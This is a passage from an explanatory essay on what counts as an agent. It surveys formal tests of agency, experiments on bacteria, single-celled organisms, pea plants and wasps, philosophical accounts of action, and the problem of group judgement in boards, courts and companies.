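The choice condition excludes every deterministic policy. An ordinary thermostat always heats after a cold reading, so H(A | S) = 0 and it fails. A chess program that always plays its highest-rated move also fails, and so does a mouse that always goes to the better side. If we add a fault that makes the thermostat ignore one cold reading in ten, H(A | S) rises to about 0.47 bits after a cold reading, and the thermostat passes this condition because it is less reliable. McGregor and colleagues found that the deterministic policies are exactly those that a goal can specify completely, so this condition excludes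 the systems whose behaviour a goal can explain best.

Systems with no goal can also pass the test. For example, a walker that moves at random in one of four directions at each step, on a large grid whose opposite edges join up, meets all three conditions. Its position leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about its next move, so it has choice. The move determines its next position, which gives an effect of 2 bits. The next position is fully predictable from the current position and the move, but it could have been reached from any of four squares, so there is an asymmetry of 2 bits.

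The asymmetry condition adds less than it seems to. By the ordinary rules for entropy,

H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S) − H(A | S)

If the system has settled into a steady pattern, S and S′ have the same entropy and the right-hand side reduces to −H(A | S), so there is an asymmetry exactly when there is choice. Hafez and colleagues report almost no asymmetry in simulations of a double pendulum, a chaotic system that performs no actions, and treat this as a baseline for physical systems without agency. But without an action term, the formula becomes H(S′) − H(S), which is close to zero for any steady system.

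For comparison, Hafez and colleagues tested policies trained to control a simulated two-legged runner. They froze the policies during the test, and the asymmetry averaged −0.56. They conclude that such systems have agency but not intelligence, which they say also requires learning, monitoring one's own learning and adapting. Their conclusion about agency depends on how much S includes. If S records everything the policy uses and the policy is deterministic, H(A | S) is zero. If S records less, the same policy can appear to choose, just as a thermostat's switching is unpredictable to somebody who knows only whether it is day or night.

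In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) require adaptation, whereas Hafez and colleagues require unpredictability. They argue that behaviour alone is misleading, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, so they look at how a system processes information. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but use it in a fixed way. Class III systems change how they process inputs as a result of their own activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them need be.

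Kagan and colleagues place simple thermostats in Class I at one point and Class II at another, but a thermostat isn't an agent in either class. A frozen policy also fails their test, because its rule no longer changes. They object to frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. But their own test still partly depends on that perspective, since we can describe the same learning program as a system whose rule changes, or as one with a fixed learning rule and a large memory that stores what it has learned.

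### Verdicts on four systems

The table below compares the tests on a rock, an ordinary thermostat, a frozen policy that plays Go well, and a walker that moves at random. Most of the results are inferences from the definitions, because few of the researchers discuss all four systems.

| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Frozen policy | Random walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals predict better than rules (Orseau and colleagues) | no | borderline | yes | no, with probability 0.92 in the gridworld |
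| Policy would adapt if actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | no | only with its designers | only with its training | no |
| States readable as beliefs, outputs as optimal (Biehl and Virgo) | yes, for a contrived task | yes | yes, if deterministic | no |
| Optimal for some beliefs and goal (McGregor and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes, but never the only optimal policy |
| Score for a goal (MacDermott and colleagues) | zero if it has only one possible action | full marks for heating only cold rooms | high for winning | zero |
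| Moves towards a target despite disturbances (Flint) | yes, if it sits in a hollow | yes, together with the room | yes, together with the game, if it wins from many positions | no |
| Choice, effect and asymmetry (Hafez and colleagues) | no | no | only if its moves are partly random or S leaves something out | yes |
| Processing changes with its own activity (Kagan and colleagues; necessary only) | no | no | no | no |

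## Are animals, plants and single cells agents?

Dogs, pea plants and bacteria all take in information about their surroundings and respond to it, so they are agents in the minimal sense, as is a thermostat. Biologists and philosophers who argue about whether a bacterium is an agent have a stronger condition in mind. Some require only that an organism keep itself alive through what it does, while others require learning, thought or even language.

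### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims with five to ten flagella, long filaments that motors rotate. Bechtel and Bich explain that when all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments work together and push the cell forward in a "run". When one or more motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles until it points in a new, random direction. The bacterium can only vary how long it runs before it tumbles, so it can't steer towards food.

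This is enough, because the bacterium tumbles less often when conditions are improving. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the concentration of food is nearly the same at both ends. It compares the present with the recent past instead of comparing two places. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with a related bacterium, *Salmonella*. They suddenly mixed the cells into a solution with a higher, uniform concentration of attractant. The bacteria stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards food.

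Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that the comparison in *E. coli* goes back about four seconds. Roughly speaking, the cell responds to the difference

D = (average level over the last second) − (average level over the three seconds before)

If D is positive, the cell becomes less likely to tumble. If D is zero, it tumbles at its usual rate of about once a second. For example, if the level in four successive seconds is 10, 10, 10 and 14, then D is 4 and the cell tends to keep running. If the level is 14 in all four seconds, D is 0. The latest reading is 14 in both cases, so the policy depends on the history, not just the current observation.

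Suppose the cell can only move up or down a gradient, at 20 micrometres per second. If upward runs last 1.5 seconds on average and downward runs last 1 second, the cell moves 30 micrometres up for every 20 it moves down. It gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or about two body lengths per second, even though half of its runs go down the gradient.

*E. coli*'s memory consists of chemical tags on its receptors. It has five types of receptor, which respond to substances such as amino acids, sugars and oxygen. The receptors control a protein called CheY, which makes a motor turn clockwise when it carries a phosphate group. One enzyme steadily attaches the tags, which are methyl groups, and another removes them at a rate that depends on recent signals. As Bechtel and Bich describe, a strong signal leaves the receptors with more tags, and the next signal then has to be stronger to have the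 same effect. The tags therefore record the recent signal level. The system works over concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000.

*E. coli*'s swimming policy is more sophisticated than an ordinary thermostat's, but it is similarly fixed. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that resemble food but that it can't use. Kenton and colleagues proposed a test that asks whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. *E. coli* would probably pass only if considered together with natural selection, the process that produced it. However, Bechtel and Bich note that its oxygen receptor also responds to how much energy the cell has, so the bacterium is somewhat sensitive to its own condition.

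### A single cell with several responses

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to algae with mucus and draws in food by beating its cilia, the tiny hairs on its surface. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he repeatedly squirted an irritant at it, the cell first bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off.

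Biologists came to doubt this after a failed replication in 1967, but that study used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim freely. According to Scientific American, a team at Harvard later repeated the experiment with the right species.

In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) tested how single cells respond to an irritant. Jennings had used a red powder called carmine, but it rarely had any effect, so they used plastic beads in a solution containing sodium azide, a poison. They released pulses of the mixture from a fine needle near each cell and filmed its response.

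Few cells went through Jennings's whole sequence in order, but among the 44 cells that both contracted and gave one of the two milder responses, 40 gave the milder response first. If there were no preferred order, we would expect about 22, with a standard deviation of √44 / 2 ≈ 3.3, so 40 is more than five standard deviations above that. All 44 cells that let go had contracted beforehand, and 30 of them had also given a milder response. This second result is weaker evidence of an order, because letting go ended the sequence, so any other response had to come before it.

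The choice between contracting again and letting go looked like a coin toss. The proportion of cells still attached fell exponentially with the number of contractions, at a rate of 0.689. The chance of letting go after any one contraction was therefore

1 − e^(−0.689) ≈ 0.50

In this model, half the cells remain attached after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. A cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to detach than one that has contracted once, so it doesn't need to store the number of past contractions.

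Dexter and colleagues call the whole sequence a form of decision-making, in which the organism "changes its mind" after repeated, similar stimulation. Whether the final step counts as a decision depends on the definition. *Decision Making in Plants* (2023) requires an organism to select between alternatives non-randomly, by evaluating them using information. A final step that works like a fair coin toss doesn't meet this definition, but the earlier change from bending to contracting still could.

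The experiment also leaves open how much the cell remembers. Dexter and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was reacting to the arrival of a pulse, the pulse's length or the build-up of azide over several pulses. If azide was building up, a cell with no memory could produce the same order by bending at a low dose and contracting at a higher one. The researchers also adjusted the timing of the pulses to each cell and didn't observe it for a fixed period beforehand. Their recordings showed one of the four behaviours before any stimulation in 10 of 70 cases. However, they could rule out having unintentionally cued the cells, partly because two cells that received the same pulse responded differently.

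Jennings's work was part of a dispute with the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who insisted that life was merely physical chemistry. The new results are consistent with physical chemistry. Dexter and colleagues suspect that the cell's membrane and the layer beneath it carry out the behaviour, since the membrane has electrical channels like those in nerve cells. A review, *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, says the mechanisms behind such behaviour in single cells are generally still unclear.

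### Pea roots and a variable supply

In *Pea plants show risk sensitivity* (2016), Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested whether plants respond to variation in their nutrient supply. They split each plant's roots between two pots. In the main experiments, both pots had the same average nutrient level, but the level was constant in one and varied in the other. They weighed the roots in each pot after three months, according to The Scientist's *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*.

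Their prediction came from risk sensitivity theory, which biologists had developed to explain how animals look for food. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* illustrates the theory with money. Most people would prefer a certain $800 to a coin toss for $1,000, since the toss is worth only $500 on average. But someone who needs $900 for the fare home should toss the coin, because $800 is not enough. Similarly, a plant should favour the variable pot when the average supply is too low for it to thrive, and the constant pot when the average is high enough.

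According to Oxford University, pea plants grew more roots in the pot with a variable nutrient level when the average was below 0.01 grams of nutrients per litre, and more in the pot with a constant level when the average was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. In the commentary *Decision-Making*, Schmid (2016) calls this a rational choice of the option that maximises fitness and says that researchers rarely observe such choices in animals.

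A much simpler rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose each root just grows according to the nutrients around it, by the following made-up amounts:

| Nutrient level | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root growth per week | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

When the average level is 2, roots grow by 1 each week in the constant pot and by an average of 3 in a pot that alternates between 0 and 4. When the average level is 6, they grow by 11 in the constant pot but by an average of only 9 in a pot that alternates between 4 and 8. The plant appears to seek risk when the average level is low and avoid it when the level is high, although nothing in the plant measures risk. The pattern comes entirely from the shape of the growth curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

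Real pea plants are probably more complicated. Kacelnik told The Wire that nutrients affect individual root tips and the plant as a whole, and that these effects must somehow combine to produce the right response. Shemesh guessed that plants have "an arsenal of simple rules". Oxford University quotes Kacelnik as saying that nobody yet knows how the plants sense variability, or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to respond to risk.

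Peas may also respond to changes in nutrient levels as well as to the levels themselves, as *E. coli* does. In an earlier experiment with 360 split-root pea plants, *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* compared steady nutrient supplies with rising and falling ones. *Decision Making in Plants* reports that some plants put more resources into roots where nutrients are increasing than into roots where nutrients are more plentiful but not increasing.

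Results from split-root experiments in general need some caution. *Ensuring robustness in scientific research, split-root assays as an example case* finds that laboratories differ in details such as when they cut the main root and how long they let the seedling recover, and that some variations in the procedure affect the outcome.

It is also unclear whether growing a root is behaviour. *Decision Making in Plants* defines behaviour as a whole organism's internally coordinated response to a stimulus, excluding responses that are easier to understand as developmental changes. The paper takes this to include plants, but the pea experiment measured root growth, which looks like a developmental change. The paper replies that plants do select between movements, but slowly and mainly through growth. For instance, dodder, a parasitic plant, grows towards a tomato plant in preference to wheat, but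 will grow towards wheat if nothing else is available.

### The wasp that repeated herself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket to feed her young. She drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect, and then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and she did the same each time.

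Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made this a standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for it. The story suggests that a wasp is no more an agent than a clockwork toy is.

In *The Sphex story* (2013), Fred Keijzer checked the anecdote against the original observations and found that the evidence is mixed and that repetition isn't the wasp's standard reaction. Fabre himself had seen wasps in another colony skip the inspection after two or three interruptions and take the cricket straight in. Later studies, up to Jane Brockmann's in 1985, also found varied behaviour. Writers in the cognitive sciences had kept repeating the clearest version of the anecdote.

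Even if every wasp did repeat the inspection forty times, this would show that one of their rules does not depend on how often they have just inspected the burrow, but it would show little about the rest of their behaviour. In the 1930s, Niko Tinbergen placed a ring of pine cones around the nest of another kind of digger wasp. Once she had got used to the ring, he moved it a short way off while she was away. She flew to the centre of the ring instead of to her nest, so she must have learned the landmark.

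### Organisms that maintain themselves

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions for agency that a bacterium meets and a thermostat doesn't. First, an agent must define itself as an individual, distinct from its surroundings. Second, it must be an active source of what it does. Third, it must regulate its activity according to norms, meaning that some outcomes count as success for it and others as failure.

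Their argument for the first condition starts from the fact that we can call any group of objects a system, such as a desk, pen and lamp that make up a workplace. Such a system has a boundary only because an observer has drawn one. If agents needed observers to draw their boundaries, the observers would need observers too, and so on without end. So some systems must set their own boundaries. A bacterium does this by building a membrane, which holds together the chemical reactions that build it. A thermostat is a unit only because a factory put its parts in one case and people use them together.

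The second condition is harder to define. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for its actions would distinguish a bacterium driving its motors from one carried along by a current. Barandiaran and colleagues object that a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind but still controls its flight with slight movements of its wings. They also consider statistical measures of whether changes in the system precede changes in the environment, but these measures depend on assumptions that may not suit complex systems.

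To meet the third condition, a system's norms must come from its own upkeep. Running out of food is bad for a bacterium because the cell then stops repairing itself and falls apart. A cold room isn't bad for a thermostat in this way, because the target temperature serves the householder, not the thermostat's upkeep. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They don't restrict this to living things and think even very simple precursors of cells could qualify.

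When a bacterium swims towards a useless chemical, this account can call the behaviour a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, because it does nothing for the bacterium's upkeep. The account has more difficulty with organisms whose most determined efforts don't serve their own survival. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims hundreds of kilometres upriver, spawns and dies. We could widen the norm to include reproduction, but then the norm would no longer come from self-maintenance alone.

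Others doubt that survival sets a standard at all. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that an animal's organs are indifferent to whether it survives. On James's view, an onlooker can say that certain reactions lead to survival, but can call them useful only if survival matters to somebody, perhaps the animal itself. Bauer defends norms in nature but concedes that this kind of objection isn't unreasonable. If James is right, the bacterium meets the first two conditions but has norms only in a figurative sense.

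### Guided by the whole organism

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling them with strings. Only the first spider guides its movements. Frankfurt sees the same contrast between a person raising an arm and the arm merely going up, so on his account action isn't limited to humans or to creatures that form intentions. He also doesn't require an animal to have built itself.

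Guidance doesn't require constant effort. Frankfurt describes a driver who lets a car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The driver still guides the car, since he is ready to intervene if necessary. The gliding bird guides its flight in a similar way, even while the wind carries it.

However, a movement isn't an animal's action just because a mechanism inside the animal guides it. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, which serves a purpose, but Frankfurt says the person doesn't guide this movement. The distinction between the individual and its mechanisms is clear for a person, but less so for a bacterium. A bacterium's receptors and motors are nearly all it has for controlling where it goes, so it's hard to say whether the bacterium guides its swimming or only its mechanisms do.

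Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) that an organism shows a primitive form of agency whenever its behaviour is coordinated and comes from the whole organism, not just one of its parts. This can include the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, but not the beating of a heart. Burge argues that such agency doesn't require perception or representation of the world. By this standard, *E. coli*'s runs are also a good candidate, since its signalling system coordinates several motors and moves the whole cell.

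The pea plant is a harder case, and whether it counts as an agent depends partly on how its roots work. If each root follows a growth curve like the one in the table, the plant as a whole isn't responding to anything, and its apparent preference is a side effect of many separate responses. If signals across the plant reduce growth in one pot because the other pot is better, the behaviour is closer to Burge's condition. *Decision Making in Plants* cites general evidence of such coordination, which is that more growth in one part of a root network often comes with less growth elsewhere.

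### Behaviour that a meaning explains

Fred Dretske argues that agency requires more than coordination. Bauer quotes his summary, "The thinking must explain the doing." In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske argues that something inside an agent must carry information about the world, and that what this internal state means to the agent must explain the agent's behavior.

Dretske's example of something that isn't an agent is a plant whose flowers change colour during the season. Botanists say the plant does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske replies that it would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Plants like this exist through natural selection, because their ancestors attracted more pollinators and left more offspring. But their ancestors' success doesn't give this plant a reason to change colour.

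A young bird that eats a monarch butterfly and becomes sick afterwards avoids butterflies that look similar. The sight of orange and black wings now makes the bird turn away because of what the pattern has come to indicate in its own experience. If monarchs had been good to eat, the same sight would have led to different behaviour. The bent metal strip in a thermostat also indicates something, the temperature, but it controls the heating because an engineer connected it for that reason.

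On this view, an animal has to learn from the consequences of what it does to be an agent. *E. coli*'s chemical memory doesn't qualify, because it affects when the cell tumbles but not which substances attract it. *Stentor*'s sequence probably doesn't qualify either, because Dexter and colleagues say it differs from conditioning. Tinbergen's wasp is a much better candidate when she flies to the pine cones. A *Sphex* wasp inspecting her burrow may not qualify if the routine is entirely innate, so an animal could be an agent in some of its behaviour but not in the rest.

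Dretske's condition has awkward results for unlearned behaviour. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon, which usually leads it to the sea. It has had no chance to learn this, so its crawl wouldn't count as an action. Yet it seems to guide its movements as well as Frankfurt's spider does, unlike a turtle that someone is dragging along.

### Language and levels of control

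Donald Davidson sets the highest standard. On his theory, an event is an action only if the person does it intentionally under some description, which requires beliefs and desires. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argues that only creatures with language have these. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature can't have a belief unless it has the concept of a belief. Someone who is surprised to find no coin in their pocket recognises that they believed something false, so they can tell the difference between what they believe and what is the case.
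2. Having that concept requires the idea of an objective truth, which different people could share or disagree about.
3. A creature gets this idea by communicating with others in a language.

Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but it would be odd to say the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Because the dog has no language, Davidson sees little basis for saying which description fits its thought. So in his terms, the dog doesn't act intentionally when it barks.

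Davidson admits he can't prove the last step. He only says that he doesn't know how else a creature could arrive at the idea of objective truth. The first step also seems doubtful, since a dog might believe that a cat is in a tree without thinking about its own beliefs. A one-year-old who reaches under a blanket for a hidden toy appears to act on a belief, despite having very little language.

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Michael Tomasello describes four kinds of agent instead of setting a single cut-off, each with one more level of control over its behaviour than the last. Goal-directed agents, with lizards as his living example, pursue a goal and adjust as they go. Intentional agents such as squirrels can also compare plans before they act. Rational agents such as great apes partly understand why events happen and can reflect on their own decisions. Humans, the fourth kind, can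 pursue joint goals and hold one another to shared norms.

Tomasello doesn't count the simplest animals, such as nematode worms, as agents, because he thinks they respond to stimuli without pursuing goals. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* quotes his remark that an agent "does not just 'aim and shoot' at its goals" but controls its actions flexibly as the situation changes. Flexible control alone wouldn't exclude *E. coli*, which gets new information every second and changes what it does. To exclude it, Tomasello needs his further condition that an agent makes informed decisions about what will work best. A lizard chasing an insect can hold back or change its approach, while a bacterium only becomes more or less likely to tumble.

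### Organisms as agents and organisms as products of selection

Biologists also use the language of agency as shorthand for claims about natural selection. A biologist might say that a hare turns white in winter to hide from foxes, although the hare has no control over the colour of its fur. The statement means that, in snowy places, hares whose fur turned white left more offspring.

The philosopher Samir Okasha warns in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) against confusing this shorthand with a claim about what an organism can do. Calling an organism an agent may mean that it has real capacities, such as flexible behaviour or learning, or it may only describe the results of selection. *The Deliberation Model* quotes him as saying that the point of the second use is to express that an organism's evolved traits, including its behaviour, are adaptive and so help it survive and reproduce.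 This second use applies to the hare's fur as well as to its running.

Okasha also points out that the description works only if an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits all evolved to serve the same goal. Some genes spread by getting into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, even though they make the organism less fertile. Treating an organism with such genes as a single agent trying to reproduce would give wrong predictions about some of its traits.

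The pea experiment shows how easily the two uses can be confused. The researchers derived their prediction from what an ideal decision-maker should do, and the peas behaved accordingly. Kacelnik told Oxford University that such findings lead researchers to model the plants' decisions as they would those of "an intelligent agent", but that they don't conclude plants are intelligent in the way animals are. The model's success is good evidence that selection has shaped the plants well, or that their growth curve happens to have the right shape, but it isn't evidence that the plants represent or weigh risk.

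Some biologists would go further and do without agency. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in 1961 that a migrating bird acts purposefully because natural selection has "programmed" it to. *The Deliberation Model* treats this as a serious challenge, because if selection has fixed a response for every combination of stimuli, it isn't clear what the word "agent" adds to the explanation. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether organisms' agency is real or only a useful fiction, and whether explanations that refer to it can be reduced to ones that don't.

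Mayr's point doesn't seem to show that agency is always a fiction. Selection may explain why birds can learn which butterflies to avoid, but not why this particular bird avoids orange and black ones. To explain that, we need to know what happened to the bird. Mayr's point is a much stronger challenge to agency in the cases of *E. coli*'s pursuit of amino acids and the colour of the hare's fur.

### Which disputes are about facts?

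Whether *Sphex* wasps usually repeat their inspection is a factual question that observers can answer by watching more wasps. An experimenter could test *Stentor*'s memory by washing the azide away between pulses and seeing whether the cell still goes from bending to contracting. For the peas, researchers could measure root growth at each constant level, use those measurements to predict growth in the variable pot, and check whether any difference is left to explain.

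Other disagreements would remain after all of these experiments. In *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, Florka (2025) argues that plants have a basic kind of agency that all living things share, but no cognition. *Decision Making in Plants* says that plants make decisions but takes no position on plant intelligence more generally. Both accept that plants adapt flexibly to their surroundings, and they differ mainly over how far to extend words first used for animals.

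Barandiaran and colleagues can agree with Dretske about every receptor and motor in *E. coli* and still disagree about whether it is an agent. They want to know what separates organisms from things like thermostats, while Dretske wants to know when an animal behaves as it does for a reason of its own. Both distinctions exist, and the disagreement is about which one the word "agent" should refer to.

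Davidson's dispute with people who attribute beliefs to dogs is partly verbal, because he has a more demanding idea of belief than they do. But he also claims that no creature without language can recognise the difference between how it takes things to be and how they are. This is a claim about animals' abilities. It would be undermined by evidence that an animal without language notices its own mistakes *as* mistakes, and doesn't merely change its behaviour after a failure.

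## Are companies, committees and states agents?

A town council receives budgets, petitions and officials' reports, and produces by-laws, contracts and planning permissions. Its standing orders specify who may speak, who may vote and how many votes a motion needs to pass. If we treat the documents it receives as observations and those it produces as actions, the standing orders and the councillors' voting habits together make up a policy, so the council is an agent in the minimal sense.

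Unlike a thermostat, a council has members who are themselves agents and often disagree. So the dispute about institutions is mostly about whether an institution has judgements and aims of its own or only its members do.

### Firms and states as single players

Economists and game theorists often treat a whole firm as one player. In a simple model of a price war, two firms each choose a high or a low price, and the model describes each firm only by its options and its profit under each combination of prices. Models of arms races treat states the same way. Such models assume that each player can carry out whatever it chooses and has a single ranking of the outcomes. The ranking must be transitive, so a firm that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

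For a shop with one owner, these assumptions are about one person. For a company with thousands of shareholders, they are fairly safe if everyone wants the largest dividend and agrees on how to get it, but less safe if the managers have aims of their own. For states, Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) is the classic warning. It explains the Cuban missile crisis first as the choices of two rational states, then as the output of military and civilian routines, and finally as the result of bargaining among officials. Allison argued that the first explanation left out much that the other two captured.

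A group can lack a single ranking of its options even if every member is rational and follows the rules. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this in 1785. Suppose three directors have to choose a city for a new factory.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Lyon | Porto | Turin |
| Ben | Porto | Turin | Lyon |
| Cleo | Turin | Lyon | Porto |

Ada and Cleo prefer Lyon to Porto, Ada and Ben prefer Porto to Turin, and Ben and Cleo prefer Turin to Lyon. Each city therefore loses to another by two votes to one. No utility function can represent the board's preferences, because it would need

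U(Lyon) > U(Porto) > U(Turin) > U(Lyon)

If the board votes on two cities at a time, the result depends on the order, so whoever draws up the agenda can pick the winner. Turin wins if the first vote is Lyon against Porto, Lyon wins if it is Porto against Turin, and Porto wins if it is Turin against Lyon. If the factory is already in Lyon, a majority would support paying a little to move it to Turin, then another majority would support paying to move it to Porto, and then another would support paying to move it back to Lyon.

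The board is still an agent in the minimal sense, because a fixed agenda and fixed voting habits produce a definite action. But a competitor who assumes the board has a single ranking of the three cities will sometimes mispredict its choice.

A choice between only two options can't produce a cycle. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure for such choices that meets a few attractive conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight. But a group that answers only yes-or-no questions can still run into trouble if the questions are connected, as the next example shows.

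### Three judges and a contract

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges reach the following views.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
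| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own findings. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that the defendant is not liable, so its stated reasons support the opposite verdict. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in their work on courts in the 1980s and 1990s, and legal scholars call the problem the doctrinal paradox.

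The same problem arises outside courts. List and Pettit (2002), in an earlier paper also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, its first two votes require the cut. But the January and June majorities may have contained different people, and only members who belonged to both must favour the cut to be consistent. A majority can therefore vote against the cut, and the party then contradicts itself even though it never voted on all three questions at once.

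List and Pettit prove that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgements are *complete* (they accept each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (they never accept both) and *deductively closed* (they accept any proposition on the list that follows from what they already accept). The theorem states that no procedure can always give the group a set of judgements with these same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

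- *universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgements;
- *anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which view;
- *systematicity*: the group's answer on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The judges' table contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's answer on a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. Two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach" and two accept "there was not both a contract and a breach", so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. That implies there was a contract, which the court did not accept.

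For larger odd-numbered groups, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. For even-numbered groups, a tie on "P and Q" is enough, because if half the group accepts it and half accepts its negation, the group must accept both or neither.

### The ways out

A group that wants consistent judgements has to give something up. It could give up universal domain, the requirement that its procedure work for every combination of consistent individual judgements, if discussion brings its members' views close enough together. List showed that they are close enough if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then always gives the group the middle member's judgements, so the group is consistent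 if that member is.

Giving up anonymity means letting one person, or a small body such as a board of directors, settle the matter. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly work this way, subject to the threat of a shareholders' revolt.

The group could also settle for incomplete judgements and adopt only what a large majority accepts. With k propositions (not counting negations separately), consistency requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. The court has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two thirds, or at least seven judges on a bench of nine. Fewer than a third of the judges then dissent from any proposition that the court adopts. Three groups of that size can't include everyone, so at least one judge agrees with everything the court has adopted. Because that judge's views are consistent, the court's judgements are too. With this threshold, however, the court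 will often reach no verdict.

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity. The judges vote only on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach, and the verdict follows from the results. The court then finds the defendant liable, and its reasons support that verdict, even though two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

The drawback can be even greater. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

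| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Premise-based voting commits the company to a sacrifice that every worker rejects. A worker who foresees this may be tempted to vote dishonestly. If Worker 1 denies that the danger is serious, that premise fails by two votes to one and everyone keeps their pay rise.

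The group also has to agree on which propositions to treat as premises. The workers could start from their unanimous "no" to the sacrifice and conclude that at least one of the three premises is false. This would be just as consistent, though they would still need a way to decide which premise to drop.

### The case for group agents

Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) gave an early argument that companies act in their own right. French adopted Davidson's requirement that an action be intentional under some description, and argued that a company can meet it through its "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisational chart, which shows who has authority over what, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's and not just an employee's.

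French imagined executives of an oil company deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting in favour. If they vote in the way the company's organisation chart requires, and joining fits its established policy, we can also say that the company joined for its own reasons. If an executive signed the same agreement without authority, the company would not have joined. One could object that real decisions often bypass the official chart, but French could reply that the decision structure includes whatever unwritten rules people in the company recognise.

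List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can themselves be agents, distinct from their members. They require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by specifying how things should be, and the capacity to process these states and act on them. For example, a company may adopt a sales forecast and a profit target, then use them to set its production. These conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so they don't exclude companies from the start.

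Pettit combines these conditions with the paradox to argue for group minds. A group that pursues a purpose over time has to keep its judgements consistent, or it can't act on them effectively. He says that a party with contradictory policies would become a laughing-stock among its own supporters. But the theorem implies that no group can guarantee consistency and also follow its members' views on every question. A group that stays consistent therefore has to depart from its members' views in some cases, and Pettit concludes that such a group is a subject distinct from its members.

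### The case against

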